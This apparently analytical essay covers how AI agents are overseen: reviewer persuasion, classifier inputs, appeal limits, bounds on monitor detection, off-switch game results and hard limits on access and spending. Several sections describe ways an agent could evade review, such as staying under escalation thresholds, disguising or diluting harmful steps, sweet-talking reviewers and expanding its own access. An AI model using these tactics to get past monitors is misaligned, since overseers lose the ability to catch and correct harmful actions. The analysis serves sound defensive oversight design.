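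These were survey participants discussing public policy, usually for about a quarter of an hour. A reviewer has a narrower question to answer, may be able to check the facts, and knows it is her job to refuse bad requests. She also often decides in seconds, which gives an agent less time to argue. The effect on attitudes had mostly faded five to ten months later, but by then an approved action would already have happened. Hackenburg and colleagues mention influence over human auditors as a concern but did not test it.

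Researchers could test this directly by keeping each action the same, varying only the agent's account of it, and comparing how often reviewers approve harmful and harmless actions. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) has a measure that would suit this test. The paper treats the model as the sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework and calculates how much the model's message raises its own expected payoff.

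### Hiding the agent's argument

An overseer can also keep the agent's argument from the reviewer. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer is a classifier, and the software removes everything the agent has written about a command before the classifier sees it, including the agent's descriptions of its own tool calls. Anthropic does this because an agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action.

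The software also removes the results of the agent's tools, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an outsider could have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic restored both kinds of text, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. The classifier had the fewest misses when it saw the commands without the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

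The classifier mainly loses information about where things came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier has no way to distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this loss to protect against planted instructions. As a compromise, separate software could confirm that the number appeared in an earlier search result without passing on the surrounding text.

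Hiding the agent's text doesn't stop the classifier from mistaking partial consent for authorisation, because the misleading words come from the user. The classifier finds apparent approval, such as earlier consent to a similar action, and doesn't check whether it covers everything the new action would do. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The classifier has to give vague requests some weight because ordinary users often make them.

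A similar problem arises when one agent delegates a task to another, because the second agent receives the instruction as if it were a message from the user. Anything the first agent decided on its own would then appear to have the user's authority. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the task, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user said.

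Human reviewers probably can't do without an explanation so easily. A command can be impossible to interpret without context, as in some of the incidents Zhong and colleagues collected. The software could show the reviewer the facts and ask for a provisional decision before it reveals the agent's argument. If she often switches to approval after reading the argument, and audits show that her provisional refusals were right, the arguments are making her decisions worse.

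### Independent evidence, fixed forms and a second reviewer

Where possible, the facts should come from a source other than the agent. For the backup folder, software can look up how many files it contains, when anyone last opened them and whether another copy exists. The software should take this information from records that the agent can't edit, since the agent in AISI's test altered the record of its own actions. Support from other people is useful only if someone has verified that they are real and independent of the agent.

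A check that catches only some unacceptable requests may achieve less than it seems to, because the agent can describe more of them favourably. Suppose the company's software catches half of the unacceptable requests in the 30% example. The agent can then give a favourable account of 60 unacceptable requests instead of 30. The software catches 30 of them, so the reviewer still sees 30 acceptable requests and 30 unacceptable ones. In this model, the check makes no difference until it catches more than four sevenths of the unacceptable requests. If it catches 90%, only seven get past it. Real agents are unlikely to adjust this precisely, but an overseer should still measure how many harmful requests get approved after adding a check, not only how many the check catches.

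A fixed request form makes omissions visible because the reviewer can see which fields the agent left empty. The form could require the agent to state what the action will change, whether anyone can undo it, which alternatives the agent considered, and where any deadline comes from. Asking for alternatives also makes it harder for the agent to present a false choice. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission prompts show whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it.

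Forms also limit length, and the persuasion study suggests that this would remove some of an AI system's advantage, though far from all of its influence. Their main drawback is that they cover only the risks their designer thought of. An agent can fill in every field accurately and still leave out the one fact that matters, so the form needs a space for anything unusual, which again gives the agent some room to win approval through wording.

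A second reviewer helps most when she hasn't seen the argument that convinced the first one. If an agent's account leads each reviewer to approve a harmful request 40% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve it 16% of the time. But if both read the same account, they may make the same mistakes. Both could then approve the request as much as 40% of the time, at which point the second review achieves nothing. Requiring two approvals also blocks more good requests. If each reviewer independently refuses 10% of them, 19% will be refused overall. That is worthwhile when the request is to delete the only copy of something, but hardly worthwhile for a change that anyone can undo.

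### Appeals and repeated requests

Companies had to deal with persistent requests long before they had AI agents. Employees lobby their managers for budgets and promotions, and the managers have to listen. In a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call the resulting losses influence costs. These include losses from people's attempts to sway decisions for their own benefit, from the attempts that succeed, and from whatever the organisation does to control them.

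In a 1988 paper, Milgrom and Roberts compare three ways to discourage such lobbying. The organisation can limit access to decision-makers, change the decision criteria to favour productive work, or pay people to spend their time differently. They show that an efficient organisation uses financial incentives only as a last resort, after changing who can take part in decisions and how it makes them. It may therefore be sensible to refuse to hear some appeals, even though a few would have been justified.

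An agent that appeals every refusal can do more harm than good, even if the reviewer corrects most of her mistaken refusals. Suppose she has refused 100 requests, 10 of them by mistake, and the agent appeals all 100 refusals. She reverses 8 of the 10 mistaken refusals, but also 9 of the 90 correct ones. If a mistaken refusal does 10 units of harm and a mistaken approval does 200, the appeals prevent 80 units of harm and cause 1,800. They would be worth hearing only if she reversed fewer than one in 225 of her correct refusals.

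The comparison with employees is imperfect, because lobbying in a company is harmful largely because it wastes employees' time, and an agent's time matters less. But an agent can write a new appeal in seconds, so it may put more pressure on the reviewer.

An overseer can limit appeals without ignoring honest ones by allowing a second request only if it contains new evidence that software can check. For example, an agent could appeal by giving the location of another copy of the backups that it has since found, but not by offering only a better argument. The overseer might also change its criteria, giving less weight to how convincing a request sounds and more to how accurate the agent's past accounts turned out to be. Penalising refused requests during training is the closest equivalent to a financial incentive, but it would also discourage worthwhile questions.

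These limits do little if the agent can resubmit the same request as a new one, or stop asking and reach the same result another way. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. For example, a user who forbids an agent to read a password file might not mind if it gets access another way, or might not want it to attempt anything that requires the password. A single "deny" button doesn't record which the user meant.

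Applying every refusal to all similar requests would block useful work. After a refusal, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block, and often there is a safer way. The reviewer's reason is the best guide to which requests are equivalent. If she refused to let the agent delete the backups because no other copy exists, her refusal should cover any action that would destroy the only copy, but not moving the folder to cheaper storage. If she wanted to keep confidential records in the building, moving the folder could be worse than deleting it. The software should therefore ask her for a reason when she refuses, and show it to whoever reviews the agent's next attempt.

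## What thresholds and human review cannot guarantee

A harmful action gets past an overseer either because nobody reviews it or because somebody reviews it and approves it. Suppose an agent takes $N$ harmful actions, a share $e$ of them reach a reviewer, and reviewers stop a share $s$ of those. The number that get through is

$$N(1-e) + N e(1-s) = N(1-es).$$

Suppose a system attempts 20 harmful actions, 70% are escalated, and reviewers stop half of those. Six actions never reach a reviewer and reviewers approve 7, so 13 get through. If the system learns to keep more of its actions below the threshold and the escalated share falls to 40%, 12 never reach a reviewer and reviewers approve 4, so 16 get through.

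The reviewers are no worse in the second case, since they still stop half of what they see. But refusals fall from 7 to 4, and an overseer who looks only at refusals could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the agent.

Because only the product $es$ matters, raising one share helps less when the other is low. Perfect reviewers would stop 14 of the 20 actions in the first case and only 8 in the second. If reviewers stop 13.6% of the harmful actions they see, as Anthropic's paid testers did, they would stop fewer than 3 of the 20 even if every action were escalated. Escalating more can also make reviewers less accurate, as in Turan's capacity model. Raising the escalated share from 70% to 100% helps only if reviewers still stop more than 35% of the harmful actions they see.

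The rule counts actions, so it can mislead when some would do much more damage than others. If one of the 20 actions would do most of the damage and stays below the threshold, stopping the other 19 prevents little of it.

### How alike harmful and ordinary actions can look

The escalated share has a ceiling that no choice of threshold can raise. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of what a monitor sees when an action is ordinary, and $P_1$ the distribution when it is harmful. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap in the probability they give to any one set of observations:

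$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0) = \max_A\,\bigl|P_1(A) - P_0(A)\bigr|.$$

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes the distance as the part of the two distributions that doesn't overlap. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

A test flags some set of observations $A$. Its catch rate is $P_1(A)$ and its false-alarm rate is $P_0(A)$, so the first can exceed the second by at most the distance. Since the miss rate is one minus the catch rate,

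$$\text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate} \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0).$$

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives this form of the bound for telling machine writing from human writing, and *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies it to monitors of AI agents.

If the total variation distance between what a monitor sees for ordinary actions and for harmful ones is 0.1, its false positive and false negative rates add up to at least 90%. A monitor that flags 2% of ordinary actions can therefore catch at most 12% of harmful ones. To catch 90% of harmful actions, it would have to flag at least 80% of ordinary ones.

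Most tests do worse than the ceiling. Suppose a monitor can check only whether a payment goes to a new supplier, as 10% of ordinary payments and 20% of harmful ones do. The distance is again 0.1. Flagging every payment to a new supplier catches 20% of the harmful ones with 10% false alarms. To get false alarms down to 2%, the monitor can flag only a random fifth of those payments, and it then catches 4% of the harmful ones. It could reach the ceiling of 12% only if the whole difference between harmful and ordinary payments lay in the small group it flags.

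The bound depends on the information the monitor receives, so a better classifier using the same fields can't exceed it, but a new source of information can raise it. If the monitor could also look up when each supplier's company was registered, the distance might rise from 0.1 to 0.6, which would raise the bound at a 2% false alarm rate from 12% to 62%.

A strategic system can push the distance back down by choosing harmful actions that resemble ordinary ones. An overseer who measured a distance of 0.6 on clumsy past cases could therefore face a much smaller one. Testers can help estimate how much smaller by trying to get harmful actions past a monitor, but only for the approaches they think of. Some harms are hard to disguise. For example, deleting a database can't be made to look like reading one if the software records what each command did to the files.

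### What more observations can add

The cumulative-sum rule relies on the fact that weak evidence from many steps can add up. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) reports that reliable detection at a distance $\delta$ takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ independent samples, or about 100 when $\delta$ is 0.1.

Suppose each step gives the monitor one score, and the scores for ordinary and harmful work follow bell curves of equal width at a distance of 0.1. If the steps are independent and the monitor flags 2% of ordinary runs, the results are:

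| Steps observed | Distance between whole runs | Ceiling from the bound | Caught by the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 12% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 33% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 81% | 68% |
| 400 | 0.99 | 100% | over 99% |

A long run of harmful steps is therefore hard to hide, even when each step looks almost normal, but a short run isn't. If the steps are independent, the distance grows at most in proportion to their number. For an agent that needs only three harmful steps, the distance is at most 0.3, and the monitor catches at most 32% of such runs. Diluting the harm has a similar effect. If 3 steps in a run of 400 are harmful and the other 397 are real work, those 397 give the monitor no evidence of the harm.

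More observations also add little if they repeat the same information. Forty log entries copied from one false description provide about as much evidence as one entry. If harmful and ordinary actions produce exactly the same observations, the distance between those observations stays zero no matter how many steps are recorded.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes an overseer who wants to know whether a program's reply to one customer depended on another customer's private data. A single record of the reply can never settle this, because a compliant program and a leaking one could both have produced it. The overseer can learn more by changing the second customer's data, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the reply changes. Moving an escalation threshold to see whether an agent's payments follow it works the same way, unless the agent recognises the experiment.

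### The off-switch game

If a monitor can't reliably catch a system that avoids review, a designer might try to build a system that prefers to be reviewed. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a system would have a reason to prefer review. In the game, a robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know the action's value to the human, $U$, which is negative if the action is harmful. Switching off has a value of zero.

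If the human approves exactly the actions that are good for her, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best choice, is

$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\bigr\}.$$

The robot's gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose the robot gives the action a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth −200. Acting at once is worth $90 - 20 = 70$ on average. Waiting is worth 90, because the human will block the harmful case. The robot gains 20 by waiting, so it has no reason to disable the switch or avoid asking.

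The result depends first on the robot and the human sharing a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot has no inherent conflict with the human and just doesn't fully know what she wants. If a system instead gained 50 from an action regardless of what she thought of it, it would lose that 50 every time she refused, so it would never do better by asking.

It also depends on how much the robot trusts the human compared with itself. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $r$ for good and bad actions alike, waiting is worth $90 - 110r$. The robot should therefore act alone if $r$ is above about 18%. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, it should act alone if $r$ is above 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

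Real reviewers seem more likely to approve too much than to refuse too much. If a reviewer approves every good action and stops 13.6% of bad ones, waiting for review is worth only 2.7 more than acting without it. That gain is smaller than the 10 subtracted for each review in the earlier examples, so even a robot that shares the reviewer's goals would do better not to ask.

Making the robot less certain would increase its incentive to wait, but the uncertainty has to be justified. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. A robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain and knows the human is irrational, but if it is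 too uncertain, it asks so often that it isn't much use.

The human's decision must also be the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on how information reaches the agent as well as on the agent's calibration.

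### When the reviewer and the system know different things

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption while keeping the shared goal and the rational human. In their main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

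| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell whether it has legacy or modern code. On version 1.0 she expects to lose by approving, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 she approves, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and the average rises to 1.75. So a system that shares its reviewer's goals exactly may still do best by acting without her approval.

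If the assistant could tell her everything it knew, she could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. But smaller improvements in what she knows can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a version in which the assistant always asks when she sees only the first digit of her version number, but stops asking about one type of code when she sees the full number. The extra information improves their joint result but reduces her oversight.

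An unescalated action is hard to interpret, because the system may have avoided review or may have reasonably judged that asking would do no good. An overseer who still wants to review such actions has to accept a worse outcome or give the reviewer nearly all of the system's relevant information, which is difficult when the system has read thousands of files and the reviewer has a minute.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to repeated decisions. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, the agent can't gain from more autonomy in a way that leaves the human worse off. The first condition is that a change in one player's behaviour alters that player's payoff by exactly as much as it alters a quantity both players share. The second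 condition concerns the burden of asking.

Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as specifications for a designer to meet by choosing rewards and penalties. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, an agent and an overseer trained this way learned to coordinate and had no safety violations. Two 30-billion-parameter language models also reduced violations on tasks that involved using tools. But the human in this game can't intervene when the agent chooses to act, and Overman and Bayati state that safety then relies on the agent voluntarily submitting to oversight. They designed the game mainly for overseers who trust too much or can't keep up, and it doesn't cover agents that hide their actions.

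### Learning safely by asking for help

Most learning algorithms improve by trial and error, which is unacceptable if one mistake could be irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves theorems about a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. In each round, the learner's action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall chance is the product of these chances over all rounds. The aim is to do almost as well as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

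Their first result is that, in the worst case, any learner that asks the mentor about a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Asking about one section reveals nothing about the others, so the learner has to guess in most of them. If each wrong guess carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe after 5,000 wrong guesses is less than 1%.

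A guarantee is possible with two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. The other, local generalisation, is that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action there, then

$$\bigl|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

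Copying the mentor's action from a situation $x'$ therefore adds a risk of at most $L$ times its distance from the present one.

The learner follows its best current estimate of the mentor's policy, but queries the mentor when a situation is too different from every relevant one it has already queried. It also queries occasionally at random to improve its estimate. Learning keeps the number of mistakes small, and querying in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. As the run gets longer, the learner's total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero.

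Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to a learner that must also do useful work in an environment where some doors close for good. Ignoring constants, the number of questions over $T$ steps grows as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, that gives about 32,000 questions for one dimension and about 530,000 for ten. These are scaling rules and not forecasts for a particular system, but they show why the 2025 paper calls the bound "only barely sublinear" for large $n$. Its authors don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

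The main limitation of these theorems for escalation thresholds is that the learner is itself the asking rule. It measures how unfamiliar a situation is, asks whenever the result is too high, and has no other goal that could give it a reason to call a strange situation familiar. Separate software could apply the rule to an agent that does have such a goal, but the agent might then describe or arrange its work to look familiar. Even if the agent doesn't try to avoid escalation, the rule needs a perfect measure of similarity, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

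The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it is reassuring when the learner matches a surgeon who almost never makes a fatal error, but not when it matches a tired reviewer clicking through prompts. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. The mentor also never tires in these models, and half a million questions would exceed any capacity in Turan's simulations.

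### Systems that know little about their overseers

Another proposal is to limit what the system knows. A program that can't represent a reviewer, a queue or a threshold can't make a plan that depends on them. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, observe that much safety research relies on systems that learn a model of human values from what people say and do. They give reasons to be cautious about designs that model people, and recommend more work on approaches that don't.

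The argument is fairly convincing for a system that searches for mathematical proofs. Such a system can work with formulas alone, software can check each proof, and the task requires no information about who reads the result. Its designers can keep approval records and staff schedules out of its data.

A narrow system can still learn in training to exploit a threshold without any planning, as in the earlier example of an agent that learned to stay just under a limit it had no concept of. Narrowness therefore protects only against planned exploitation, and the overseer still has to check what behavior training has rewarded.

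Useful tasks often require the knowledge that a designer would want to leave out. An assistant that answers email needs to know who people are, what they want and how they are likely to react. A coding agent may have to work on the software that handles approvals. Language models also learn from huge amounts of human writing, including plenty about managers, auditors and how people get around them.

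Narrowing a system's knowledge to exclude people, in order to prevent evasion, may also remove its reason to defer to them. In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it understands that the human's refusal is evidence about what she values. A robot that saw her refusals as no more meaningful than power cuts would lose that reason to wait, and its designer would need to enforce review by other means.

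Withholding specific facts is more practical. An agent can know that reviewers exist without knowing the exact threshold, how many reviewers are on duty or which arguments worked last time. As with a secret threshold, this makes evasion less precise, but the benefit shrinks as the agent sees more verdicts. It protects less against a hijacker, who can include the missing facts in the instructions.

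### What an escalation path achieves when a system uses it

In a 2025 experiment, Gomez found that giving models an escalation channel reduced harmful acts in simulated workplaces. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that such simulations test whether a model with more autonomy than usual could behave like a trusted employee who starts to work against the company. Anthropic built its scenarios to put models under stress and thought the exact situations unlikely to occur. At the time of publication, it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

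An escalation channel can help even if it detects nothing, because it gives the system another option. An agent that sees no permitted way to deal with a conflict may do something harmful, but it has less reason to if it can hand the problem to a person who will consider it. In the accounting rule, this lowers $N$, the number of harmful actions attempted, and raises the share that reach a reviewer. This is a good reason to make the channel easy for agents to use and to answer them quickly.

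The result concerns systems that are willing to use the escalation channel. A system that expects the reviewer to refuse, and cares more about the action than about permission, has no reason to use it. An experimenter could test this by increasing the reward in steps for a harmful act that the reviewer is known to refuse, and recording when the model stops using the channel. An overseer would also want to know whether models escalate serious conflicts or mainly harmless ones.

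### Limits that do not depend on detection

An overseer can also restrict what a system is able to do, regardless of what it intends or who is watching. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares a misaligned AI system to an employee who misuses access that the organisation has granted. If the overseer removes that access, no threshold is needed to separate suspicious uses of it from ordinary ones.

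For example, an agent that matches invoices to orders needs to read the accounts, but it doesn't need to send money. If it can only prepare payments, and a separate program with its own credentials sends them after approval, the agent can't avoid review by making a payment look ordinary. In the accounting rule, $e$ therefore becomes 1 for payments, but $s$ stays the same because the agent could still get a bad payment approved. For files that the agent has no reason to open, removing access works better still, because it doesn't rely on a reviewer to catch a mistake.

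Permissions have to match the task, which is hard when nobody knows in advance what the task requires. Users respond by granting broad access to avoid interruptions, as they do with approval prompts. Temporary permissions help because an overly broad grant doesn't last for months. For example, an agent can get write access to one folder for an hour and then lose it automatically.

Reversible actions limit harm even when the overseer doesn't recognise it beforehand. If deleted files stay for 30 days in a store that the agent can't reach, someone can restore them. Somebody still has to notice the loss within the 30 days, but that is usually much easier than predicting it. If there is a 5% chance each day that someone notices a missing file, the chance that someone has noticed is 5% after one day and about 79% after 30. An overseer with weak detection can therefore gain a lot by keeping copies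 for longer.

Reversibility also reduces the number of requests, because the cost rule sends fewer actions to review when mistakes are easy to undo. Reviewers can then spend their time on irreversible actions, such as sending a secret to an outsider.

A cap on total damage limits losses no matter how often monitors or reviewers miss something. If the agent's account holds $10,000 and nobody refills it during the month, the agent can't spend more than $10,000, even if every monitor fails and every reviewer approves. A cumulative limit that sends further payments to a person doesn't provide the same guarantee, because that person might approve them. If the agent saves the company $3,000 a month, using it is profitable even if the company loses the whole $10,000 in as many as 2 months out of 10. The company can calculate this without knowing how good its classifier is, but it still needs a rough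 idea of how often it could lose the full amount.

Somebody will want to raise the cap when legitimate work reaches it. A strategic system then gains more from getting an increase approved than from any other request, and that decision is again subject to the weaknesses of human review. The company can instead decide increases between tasks, on a fixed schedule and without a request from the agent, though this will sometimes delay a legitimate purchase.

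All these limits work only if the system can't change them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* cites research in which models covertly expanded their own access, and OpenAI's long-running model found a weakness in its sandbox. The software that enforces a limit should therefore run where the agent has no credentials, and the company should test it like any other security barrier. Securing the limits is still a narrower problem than judging the system's intentions, because a tester can check whether a payment from an empty account fails.

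An agent can cause harm in systems it has no permission to use. For example, an agent without access to a company's servers can write a program with a hidden fault, which an engineer then installs there. Limits on the agent's spending and file access don't prevent this. The program needs its own limits, based on what it could do on the server if its author were careless or hostile.
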